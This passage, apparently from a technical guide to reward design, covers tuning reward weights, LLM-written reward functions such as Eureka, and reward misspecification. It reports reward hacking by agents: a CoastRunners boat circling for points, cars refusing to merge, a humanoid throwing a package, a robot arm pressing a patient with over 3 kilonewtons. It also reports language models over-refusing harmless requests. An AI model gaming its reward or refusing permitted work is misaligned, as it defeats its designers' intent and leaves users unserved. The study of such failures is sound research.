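Suppose the reward model scores a polite refusal at 0.2 and a judgemental one at 0.9, and the two differ only in the statement "criticises the user". With a weight of −1 on that statement, the judgemental refusal scores −0.1 and the loss is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. With a weight of −2, it scores −1.1 and the loss is zero. The weight has to be large enough to overcome the reward model's preference for the wrong answer, and the program calculates such a weight from the examples. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop and doesn't require training the language model, so the designer can check the rankings before running reinforcement learning.

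Human evaluators found no forbidden content in 97.3 per cent of the trained model's answers, and the model complied with 97.0 per cent of harmless requests. A model trained on safety rankings from human annotators scored 100 and 84.7 per cent on the same two measures, refusing, for example, to explain how to steal a base in baseball. A model trained only to be helpful scored 93.6 and 98.1 per cent.

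Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. They sorted answers into five classes and gave them evenly spaced values: 1 for an ideal answer, 1/3 for one with small flaws of style, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for forbidden content. In a second version they multiplied all these values by ten. The results below come from a smaller model and an automatic evaluation. (The appendix table that lists them seems to have the headings of two columns the wrong way round, so the order here follows the paper's text.)

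| Source of the weights | No forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to rankings | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The hand-set weights made the model somewhat safer but also more prone to refuse harmless requests. Multiplying the weights by ten changed the safety and over-refusal rates by less than 3 percentage points each, but it greatly changed the style of refusals. This is probably because an ideal refusal originally earned only 0.67 more reward than a slightly flawed one, a difference that the reward model's own preferences could outweigh. The larger weights raised that difference to 6.7.

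Fitting the weights gave the best balance between safety and refusals, but the fitted and hand-set rewards differed in more than how their weights were chosen. The fitted reward could use every statement separately, while the hand-set one used only the five classes. The automatic evaluation also relies on the same statements as the training reward, so it favours any method that rewards them strongly.

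Changing the proportion of dangerous to harmless prompts in training, like changing the weights, traded safety against refusals. Poor ranking data can also cause too many refusals. In the first version of the human data, only a third of the harmless prompts included a refusal as an example of a bad answer. The resulting model refused every harmless request in the test, although safety data made up just 1 per cent of its reward model's training data.

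The approach depends on splitting a style into statements that a grader can check reliably. The largest grader judged 94 per cent of statements correctly on average, and the smallest 44 per cent. Mu and colleagues expect subjective qualities, such as what makes an essay good, to be harder to split up. A fighter's "menace" would probably be just as hard.

### Learning the style term from recorded play

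If a designer can play a style but can't describe it, a program can learn the style term of the reward from recordings. The imitation reward for the Super Mario agents came from a discriminator, a network that distinguishes human actions from the agent's. MultiGAIL, the method in *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ahlberg, Sestini and colleagues, 2023), trains one discriminator for each style and a single agent that learns from all of them.

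Each discriminator learns to give 1 to situations and actions from its own recordings and −1 to those from the agent. If D is its output for the agent's latest action, the style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

The reward is 1 for an action that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's (D = 1), 0.75 for an uncertain case (D = 0), and 0 for an action it classifies as the agent's (D = −1). As the agent improves, the discriminator keeps learning to detect the remaining differences between the two, so the reward term changes during training. The agent also receives as input a weight between 0 and 1 for each style, which multiplies that style's reward. It is therefore a weight-conditioned agent whose style terms come from recordings instead of formulas.

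Ahlberg and colleagues at Electronic Arts tested MultiGAIL in a racing game with a careful and a reckless driver, using about 10,000 recorded steps of each. On one measure of how far two sets of actions differ, MultiGAIL came much closer to the careful driver than an agent trained on that style alone (3.75 against 19.44, where lower is better). On another measure, the single-style agent was slightly closer. In a second game, where the agent crosses a city by jumping, zigzagging or sidestepping, MultiGAIL and the single-style agents did about equally well.

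Blending styles was less predictable. When the researchers asked for jumping and zigzagging together, jumps made up 40 per cent of the agent's actions and turns 21 per cent. When they added sidestepping at the same strength, jumps fell to 5 per cent and turns rose slightly to 24 per cent. Requesting styles at equal strength does not produce equal parts of each, so a designer who wants a particular blend has to search for it.

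Recordings replace the formula for the style term, but its weight must still be chosen. The total reward is a weighted sum of task reward and style reward, and Ahlberg and colleagues set both weights to 1 in all their experiments. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, since the agent can earn up to 1 for style at every step. The researchers report that changing the style inputs did not harm the agent's general performance, but they give no success rates. The tasks were simple journeys to a goal, which all the demonstrators completed in their own style, so task and style hardly conflicted. In Super Mario, where task and style conflict more, each of the three agents had a different imitation weight. One way to find this weight automatically would be to set a minimum success rate with its own multiplier, as in the arena experiments.

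### Treating the designer's weights as evidence

These methods all take the designer's numbers or examples at face value. *Inverse Reward Design* instead treats a finished set of weights as a clue to what the designer wanted. How much can be learned from the weights depends on the situations in which the designer tested them.

In the paper's example, an engineer designs a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on grass and dirt. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and drives through it. A large penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour in any of her tests, so leaving it out is no evidence that she considers lava harmless.

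The method makes this precise by assuming that a designer is more likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the test situations, judged by the true objective:

probability of choosing weights w ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that w produces in testing)

The number β (beta) measures how reliable the designer is. Suppose she chose a reward that sends the robot round the grass over one that sends it across four squares of grass. If each square is truly worth −1, the two routes are worth 0 and −4, and with β = 1 she would make this choice 98 per cent of the time. If each square is truly worth +1, she would make it only 2 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, the robot can therefore be 98 per cent sure that she dislikes grass. With β = 0.25, for a less reliable designer, the figure drops to 73 per cent. Neither route crosses lava, so her choice is equally likely under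 both possible values of lava, and the odds for lava stay even.

The robot can then plan cautiously, for instance by judging each route by the worst plausible weights. If each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and the route through the lava takes 5 steps while the route around it takes 9, the reward as written favours the lava. But if crossing lava might also subtract 100, the worst case is −105 for the short route and −9 for the long one, so the robot goes round. In small grid worlds, agents that reasoned this way did substantially better than agents that followed the written reward literally.

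In the game with three fighting styles, health weights of 0.1 and 0.6 both produce Rush. A designer who stops tuning at 0.6 has shown that Rush was acceptable in the bouts they watched, but has learned very little about whether 0.6 is the right weight for health. If the studio later adds an archer, against whom the two weights lead to different behaviour, those earlier bouts give no good reason to trust 0.6.

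The drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid harmless snow, for the same reason that it avoids lava. The calculation is also demanding, because judging how informative the designer's choice was requires solving a planning problem for every alternative reward to find the behaviour it would have produced. *Inverse Reward Design* approximates this by sampling a limited number of alternatives.

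The method also assumes that the designer did a reasonable job. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires that the rewards the designer could have chosen and the learning algorithm they had in mind are known, and that the chosen reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment. Designers who tune by trial and error may meet the last condition for the situations they watched. But if a deadline made them stop while the agent was still playing badly, the program's inferences from their weights will be wrong.

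Testing in more situations makes the evidence stronger. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment instead of one for all of them, and treats each reward as a separate observation of the true objective. This made the designers' work easier and improved performance. A studio could likewise tune a fighter's weights separately for each type of opponent, which is easier than finding one set that suits them all, and have the program infer a common objective.

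## Reward functions written and revised by language models

In most of these methods, a person chooses the reward terms and a program finds the weights. A language model can write the terms as well. It reads a description of the task, writes a reward function as code, and revises the code based on the training results. This automates the cycle of training, watching and revising that designers otherwise do by hand.

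### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this loop its usual form. They supplied GPT-4 with part of the source code of a simulated robot's environment, without its reward, and a short description of the task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible. Each round then has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions, each built from named terms.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains one agent on each candidate.
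3. A fitness function, which comes with the task, scores every agent, and the program keeps the reward whose agent scored highest.
4. The program lists how the fitness and each reward term changed during training, and GPT-4 uses the list to write 16 revisions of the winner.

A search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so they trained up to 400 agents to find one reward.

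*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of a smaller version, with eight candidate rewards for a robot arm pressing a button. All eight ran without errors, and each was used to train an agent for a million steps. The best agent succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst in none. The program kept the best reward and sent the model the history of its terms (reach, press and center), and the model wrote a revised version. Choosing between the candidates mattered a great deal, even though the same model wrote them all from the same instructions. Luck in training may account for part of the gap in success rates.

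Many revisions change the weights. For a robot hand that turns an object, GPT-4 began with an unweighted sum of a rotation term and a distance term. It later gave them weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and added a penalty for spinning too fast, with a weight of 0.2. The researchers instruct GPT-4 to rescale any term whose values are much larger than the others', and to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training. The first rule is crude because a large term that never varies has no influence. Still, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent when GPT-4 did not have the history of the terms' values.

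Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. Eureka had an advantage because its search selected rewards using the same fitness function used to score the results, but the experts also had one because every agent trained with settings that suited their rewards.

For the humanoid, the fitness function measures only forward progress, not style, so a stable run and a wild one at the same speed get the same score. In a separate experiment, a person replaced the automatic summary with comments in everyday language on how the humanoid ran. The researchers showed 20 people videos of the resulting agent and of Eureka's best agent. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, even though it was slower.

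### Revising a reward or writing another

The improvement over several rounds could come from the feedback or from having more candidate reward functions to choose from. Eureka compared two rounds of 16 candidates with a single round of 32, and the two rounds gave better results.

Later evidence is less clear. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied simple grid worlds in which an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. In one of them, the agent succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time with no extra reward, and 97.6 per cent after a language model had written a reward and revised it up to three times. Common faults in the first attempts were giving small bonuses repeatedly, which let the agent collect them without finishing the task, and misreading the environment's variables.

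However, the model had also received written warnings about such faults when it revised its rewards. When the researchers included the same warnings in the instructions for first attempts, the benefit of revising depended on the task and the model. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Writing several rewards and keeping the best was also competitive with revising. Much of the gain may therefore come from telling the model what usually goes wrong, which requires no training runs.

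The researchers in the button-press study split a budget of 16 candidate reward functions in different ways, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three. Feedback between rounds seems to help mainly when the first round leaves the task unsolved.

### Racing without a fitness function

Eureka requires a fitness function, which designers who want a particular style rarely have. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) instead used human comments and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The goal was an agent that wins races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship.

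In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions as weighted sums and set the weights itself. A filter kept the five with the highest trajectory alignment coefficient, measured against preferences from earlier rounds. Once the five agents had trained, the vision-language model received up to three minutes of each agent's driving, in 15-second clips with numerical data about the race. It described the clips in pairs, and a language model read the descriptions and chose the better driver. The program ranked the agents after all ten pairwise comparisons. A researcher then watched the top-ranked agent and wrote comments for the next round.

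A search had four rounds and trained 20 agents in total. Full training takes about ten days, but each agent in the search trained for a fifth of that, or about two days. Training the 20 agents one after another would therefore take about 40 days, plus ten for the final agent.

The researchers ran ten searches with the full system and ten with each of two simpler versions. One version wrote a single reward function per round but kept the human comments. The other replaced the comments with a language model's description of the driving. They compared the resulting agents with GT Sophy, Sony's existing agent. Experts had refined its reward function over a long period. The researchers counted an agent as clean if it spent no more time in collisions or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents, and they treated any agent that exceeded either limit as having finished last.

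| Result, out of ten searches | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean final agent | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Finished higher than GT Sophy on average | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The full system reliably produced a clean racer and sometimes beat the experts' reward. Human comments made the biggest difference to clean racing and took little work because the person watched only one agent per round. That person was one of the researchers, and a designer who knows less about racing might give less useful comments.

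To check the vision-language model's choices, the researchers asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents. The people agreed with one another 79 per cent of the time, and the model agreed with them 74 per cent of the time. With the numerical data alone, the model's agreement was 71 per cent, and with the images alone it was 63. The people had judged from video only. The model's preferences thus depended more on the numbers than on the pictures, and a studio whose game does not record such data should expect worse results. (The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and newer ones may be better at judging video.)

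The filter probably contributed little. In a later test, the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict clearly better than chance which reward would train the preferred agent, and a search had at most 30 by its last round.

Ma and colleagues also requested two unusual styles: racing in reverse, and drifting as much as possible while otherwise racing normally. A single search produced each style, according to people who watched the agents. Ma and colleagues report no measure of style, such as the share of time spent sliding, and no comparison with a hand-written reward. The experiment shows that a sentence can be enough to produce a recognisable style, but not how reliably this works or how much it slows the agent.

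### Almost the same reward, worse driving

The generated rewards contained much the same terms. All 200 that the researchers examined rewarded progress and penalized collisions and leaving the track in some form. The researchers took the best generated reward as a reference and adjusted the weights of the others to match it. They measured the match by correlation, which is 1 when two rewards rise and fall in exact proportion across the steps of recorded races. After the adjustment, the average correlation was nearly 1. The rewards apparently differed mostly in their weights, so the weaker ones might have needed only better weights.

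To test this, the researchers adjusted the final rewards from two poor searches and trained new agents on them. Both adjusted rewards correlated almost perfectly with the reference reward. One led to better driving than before. Agents trained on the other finished higher than before but had more collisions than the reference reward would suggest.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward consists of progress, which varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, minus a penalty for each collision. Collisions occur at one step in a thousand, independently of progress. Rewards with penalties of 10 and 5 have a correlation of 0.99, and even a reward with no collision penalty has a correlation of 0.95 with the one that uses 10. Collisions are so rare in the recordings that they barely affect the correlation, but they matter a lot to the agent's decisions. If a risky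 overtaking move gains 7 in progress and causes one collision, its total reward is -3 with a penalty of 10 and +2 with a penalty of 5. An agent trained with the penalty of 5 will learn to make that move, and its races will contain many more collisions than the recordings did.

The evidence is thin, with two rewards and three training runs for each. But a high correlation on old recordings cannot replace training an agent and watching it. A designer comparing two rewards on recordings should include plenty of the rare events that matter, such as collisions, and compare the rewards on those separately.

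### A package thrown instead of pushed

An agent can complete a task in a way that contradicts its instructions. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a humanoid must walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. Eureka found a reward that made the humanoid throw the package instead. The package reached the target, so the success rate did not show the problem.

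Their own system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks and has a vision-language model score videos of the agent on each one. In one round, the humanoid leaned its upper body against the package instead of using both hands. The model scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 out of 1, with an explanation, and then rewrote the code so that the reward for moving the package was multiplied by a measure of contact with both hands. This is a conditioned reward, like a length bonus given only to correct answers. A larger weight on hand contact might also have worked, but the agent could still have earned the movement reward without using its hands.

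On this task, RDA's agents reached full success early in the search, when they scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. By the end they scored 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on this measure and Eureka 0.47, although RDA's success rate was slightly lower. The scores came from GPT-4.1, a vision-language model. RDA had used another, GPT-5, to judge its candidates, so part of its lead may reflect scoring tendencies that the two models share with each other but not with people.

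### Six methods on equal terms

Each new method came with its own tasks, language model and training set-up, so the published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs the methods in one program, and compares six of them, including Eureka and RDA, on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Each search trained 40 agents, except for one method's, which trained four.

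The differences between the methods were small. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate reward functions and combines them instead of revising only the best one, did best on three of the four sets of tasks and came second to RDA on the other. No other method was consistently ahead of the rest.

Extra rounds brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because nearly all the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjust the coefficients rather than the structure. If so, the language model does the same job as a designer tuning by hand and has no obvious advantage over a simple numerical search. They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the reward that came with the task, ignoring differences that cannot affect the best policy. For most methods, the rewards moved no closer over five rounds, and the distance was almost unrelated to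 how well the agents performed.

Next, the researchers switched 30 design choices on one at a time in three of the methods, using nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last one
- giving the model summarised feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation

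With 30 tests at this level of confidence, about one choice would seem to help by chance even if none did, so one of the four may not really help. Nine tasks are also too few to rule out modest benefits from the other 26. Even so, the researchers had proposed many of the failed ideas, which is a reason to distrust intuition about what improves such a system. They also combined a few simple choices into two methods, which ranked first and second across all the tasks.

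### What two raters can show

Benchmark scores do not show whether the behaviour looks right, so two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced each clip. They scored the clips for completion (whether the agent did the task) and most of them also for naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected).

The correlation between the two raters' scores was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. This fits the idea that people agree more readily on whether a job is done than on how it should look. But the two raters had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the true agreement were equal. Raters also agreed less with their own earlier scores on naturalness (a correlation of 0.71) than on completion (0.91), so some of the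 disagreement between them reflects each rater's own uncertainty rather than a difference in taste.

In HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks, 67 agents had to walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reward that the benchmark counts as success, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and many flailed their limbs. To test whether training was the cause, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the nine agents. The benchmark's reward therefore has the same flaw as many hand-written ones, and ranking candidates by it gives a normal walk no advantage.

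In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the task's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this is enough to cause severe pain. The reward included terms for contact force, but they did not prevent the policy from pressing this hard.

Two raters are enough to establish that an agent can score well without behaving as intended. One agent that hops backwards and scores well disproves the claim that the score measures walking, and few people would need a larger panel to confirm that it is hopping. The simulator measures the force on the patient's arm, so that result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

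Ratings from two people cannot show how often such failures occur or what people in general consider natural. The researchers chose the clips to cover a range of scores, so the proportion that look unnatural does not estimate the proportion for agents as a whole. Both raters also knew the study's purpose and were familiar with the tasks. For a style people disagree about, such as how menacing a fighter should be, a designer would need many more raters, preferably players.

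### Scoring the candidates

Language models can do much of the work of writing reward terms and adjusting weights, which leaves the designer with the problem of scoring the candidates. A scoring mistake can do more damage here because the search looks for rewards that score well. Even random errors make the winner's score too high on average, as they do when a designer keeps the best of many training runs. If the scoring is biased, for example towards fast movement, the search will favour agents that exploit the bias.

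A vision-language model does not yet solve this. In the BIRD study, when agents performed badly, Claude Opus 5's scores were about as close to the benchmark scores as the human raters' were. For the best agents, the model's average error nearly doubled to about 0.42, while the raters' stayed near 0.23. The benchmark scores are flawed, so model error may not explain the whole gap. Still, a search depends most on its judge in the later rounds, when the judge must distinguish a good agent from a slightly better one.

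Designers can improve the scoring without knowing anything about reward weights. They can describe how the agent should do the task as well as what it should achieve, and give the judge measurements that video does not show, such as force or speed. They also need to watch the winning agents. In BIRD, the vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task, and people noticed only when they looked at the clips.

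## When the tuned reward is a proxy: wrong weights and missing terms

A tuned reward can still differ from what the designer wants, whether a person, a program or a language model chose the weights. When it does, the reward is a proxy, and an agent that gets better at earning it may behave worse. Changing the weights fixes some of these differences, but others require a new reward term.

### Three kinds of fault

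In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) divide faulty rewards into three kinds. Their main example is a simulated road that self-driving cars share with human drivers, where the designer wants short journeys with little acceleration.

| Fault | On the road | In the fighting game | Can new weights repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The penalty on acceleration is too small | The weight on health is too large | Usually, if some weights select the wanted behaviour |
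| A term that measures the wrong thing | Average speed replaces journey time | Attacks per second stand for aggression | Only if another term happens to penalise the bad behaviour |
| A term that covers only part of the situation | Sensors measure speed on the motorway but not on side streets | The reward counts damage from punches but not from falls | Rarely, because the uncovered part earns nothing at any weight |

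Pan and colleagues call the second fault ontological and the third one scope.

A missing term is harder to classify. Mathematically, it is an extreme misweighting, since leaving a term out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. But in practice, the designer cannot raise the weight of something the program doesn't compute, and may not have thought of it at all. Pan and colleagues classify a missing political cost in one of their simulations as an ontological fault.

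### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a Covid outbreak, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on what researchers call the true reward, which represented the designer's objective. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks, and recorded whether the true reward fell.

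| Simulation | Fault | What was wrong | True reward fell | Fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Wrong measure | Speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Partial coverage | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid | Misweighting | Health cost too small | No | No |
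| Covid | Missing term | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Wrong measure | Survival without shooting instead of game score | No | No |
| Insulin | Wrong measure | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweighted rewards did harm, compared with four of the other five. This fits the idea that misweighting is the milder fault, but the sample is small and the researchers chose the faults themselves. They plot the misweighting results without listing the weights, so a reader cannot tell how far off the weights were.

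The "No" entries also need careful interpretation. In Riverraid, a larger network did not make the misweighted reward harmful, but longer training did. The true reward at first rose with the proxy, then fell. Some agents trained to survive without shooting also survived by exploiting a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the clock keeps running.

The clearest sharp change came from replacing journey time with average speed in the reward. Agents with small networks merged onto the motorway and slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged. Suppose 19 cars on the motorway drive at 22 metres per second if a twentieth car merges at 20 metres per second, and at 25 if it stops. Stopping earns more reward because the average speed is 23.75, compared with 21.9 for merging. It also cuts the 19 cars' time over two kilometres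 from 91 seconds to 80, but the twentieth car never completes its journey.

Raising the weight on speed only makes stopping more attractive, and raising the penalty on acceleration doesn't help because a parked car never accelerates. The designer has to measure journey time.

In the Covid simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of strain. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but the public might not have accepted such early restrictions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives the weights for this task. The proxy has weights of 10 on infections, 0.1 on keeping restrictions low and 0.01 on changing them smoothly, while the true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10. A designer could raise the weight on low restrictions as a rough substitute for political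 cost, but this would discourage necessary restrictions as much as premature ones.

Whether the insulin agents' behaviour counts as a fault depends on whose objective is used. The more capable agents reduced the patient's health risk, which many people would call an improvement. They also used more insulin, and the true reward represented a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall.

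Network size was not the only measure of capability. In the traffic simulation, agents that could control their acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. A reward tuned on a small agent may therefore fail with the final one, just like a reward tuned on a briefly trained agent. (These experiments are from 2022 and used small networks.)

### A misweighting with all its numbers

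*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates misweighting with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the robot receives a reward of 1 for each room it cleans. If the robot has time for all three rooms, it cleans them all, and the wrong weights do no harm.

Suppose the robot's battery lasts long enough to clean either the attic and bedroom or only the kitchen. The written reward gives each room a weight of 1, so the robot cleans the attic and bedroom for a total of 2 and leaves the kitchen dirty. But the owner values those two rooms at 2.5 together and the kitchen at 3. The designer can fix this without adding a term by setting the kitchen's weight to anything above 2 and keeping the other weights at 1.

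If the owner valued the kitchen at 2 instead of 3, the equal weights would be harmless in every comparison between sets of rooms. The weights don't have to be exact, as long as they put the available choices in an acceptable order.

Leaving a room out of the reward can also be harmless. If the owner values each room at 1 and the reward omits only the kitchen, it never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner values more. If the reward omits both the bedroom and the kitchen, it scores the attic alone above those two together, although the owner values them twice as much.

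### The boat that never finished

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known example of a flawed proxy reward. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and assumed that the score would reflect how well it raced. People understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

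The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20 per cent more than human players on average.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. Either way, the reward had no term for finishing, so changing the existing weights could not have fixed it.

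A simple calculation shows what happens when the designer adds a finishing reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 every ten steps by circling, with the next target ten steps away and γ = 0.99. Circling forever is worth

0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + … = 0.904 / (1 − 0.904) ≈ 9.5

If the agent could finish immediately and end the episode, a finishing reward above 9.5 would make it do so. If the finish is 50 steps away, discounting multiplies the reward by 0.605, so the reward has to exceed 15.6.

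The agent also has no reason to circle a few times and then leave. Let X be the discounted value of heading for the finish now. Circling n times first is worth

(1 − 0.904ⁿ) × 9.5 + 0.904ⁿ × X

This is a weighted average of 9.5 and X. If X is larger, the agent should leave at once, and if it is smaller, the agent should never leave. A small change in the finishing weight therefore turns a boat that circles forever into one that goes straight to the finish.

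Suppose the designer sets the finishing reward to 20. From 50 steps away it is worth 12.1, and the agent finishes. From 100 steps away it is worth only 7.3, which is less than the same loop is worth. A tighter loop with a target every four steps is worth 24.4, more than finishing at any distance. Raising γ to 0.999 also makes the original loop worth 99, so a finishing reward of 20 is far too small.

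The designer could make the finishing reward large enough to outweigh every possible loop. If the agent could earn at most 1 per step, a loop would be worth up to 99 at γ = 0.99, and outweighing it from 100 steps away would take a finishing reward of about 270. The targets would then have almost no effect on the agent's route, which is a problem if the designer wanted the boat to hit targets on the way. Rewarding each target only once removes the incentive for every loop, wherever it is and whatever the discount factor. The Super Mario reward had a similar safeguard, which limited how much the killer could earn in each stretch of the level.

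### When one reward can safely replace another

Skalse and colleagues ask when a designer can optimise a proxy without any risk. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that moving from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies that includes all small changes to the action probabilities of at least one policy. Under these conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The result also holds when the set contains only policies nearly optimal for the proxy, so a designer cannot avoid this result by ignoring badly trained agents.

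Two weighted sums of the same terms generally give the same ranking only if the ratios between their weights are the same. In the game with three fighting styles, changing the health weight by 0.1 is enough to change the ranking. With the true weight of 0.5, Mixed scores 0.825 and Defensive scores 0.800. With the designer's weight of 0.6, Mixed scores 0.870 and Defensive scores 0.880. The two rewards rank these two styles in opposite orders, so they are hackable.

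Yet both weights select Rush, so a perfectly trained agent would behave as the designer wants. The wrong weight matters only if training stops before the agent finds Rush or something prevents the fighter from rushing. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict and that a hackable reward may never be hacked. A designer who only adjusts weights can still get a good result, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee over all policies.

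When the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, the written reward can differ from the true one safely, meaning that it never reverses a ranking. If the fighter can use only the three fixed styles, a true weight of 0.5 and a written weight of 0.4 rank them in the same order. A written weight of exactly 4/7 (about 0.57) ties Mixed and Defensive but still reverses no ranking. Allowing random mixtures of the styles removes this safety. A fighter that plays Rush in 30 per cent of bouts and Defensive in the rest scores 0.830 at a weight of 0.5, just above Mixed, but at a weight of 0.4 it scores 0.768, below Mixed at 0.780.

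Skalse and colleagues claimed that every finite list of policies with at least two that really differ allows a harmless difference of this kind. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward rises, falls or stays flat along that line, so two differing policies cannot earn equal reward while the others earn different amounts.

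The same paper extends the analysis to simulators. A simulator that predicts the wrong consequences can rank two policies incorrectly even when the reward is perfect. The Riverraid bug might have this effect for someone who wanted to fly a real plane. The guarantee for finite lists of policies does not apply here. A designer who sees strange behaviour in a simulator should therefore check the simulator before changing any weights.

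### What happens to a quality the reward omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study rewards that include only some of the qualities the designer cares about. Skalse and colleagues summarise the result as showing that optimising such a reward can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each further increase in a quality adds less benefit, and that improving one quality requires giving up more and more of the others.

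In an invented example, a fighter spends a share x of each bout attacking and the rest on feints and footwork, which make the bout interesting to watch. The designer values both, so scores a bout as ln x + ln(1 − x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The written reward contains only ln x.

| Share spent attacking | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.41 |
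| 99% | −0.01 | −4.62 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.21 |

The last two rows differ by only 0.01 on the written reward but by 4.6 on the true one. The agent gives up almost all its footwork for a tiny gain because the written reward includes no penalty for losing it. Multiplying the attack term by any positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so the designer has to add a term for footwork or set a minimum for it.

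This result depends on the assumptions, though. If footwork also helped the fighter land attacks, the agent would keep some of it without being rewarded for it. And if a bout with no footwork were merely dull, the true reward could not fall below a certain level. A designer should worry most about omitted qualities that compete with the rewarded ones and that players would miss badly.

### The angle between two rewards

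Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, the proxy and the true reward often rise together early in training, and then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains this pattern geometrically and uses the explanation to decide when to stop training.

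In the fighting game, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its win rate and the share of health it keeps, and each reward's score rises fastest in one direction. If the true weight on health is 0.5 and the designer writes 1, the two directions are (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), about 18 degrees apart. An untrained fighter wins 20 per cent of bouts and keeps 20 per cent of its health. Suppose training takes it first to Rush and then gradually to Defensive.

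| Stage | Win rate | Health kept | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Rush | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Defensive | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

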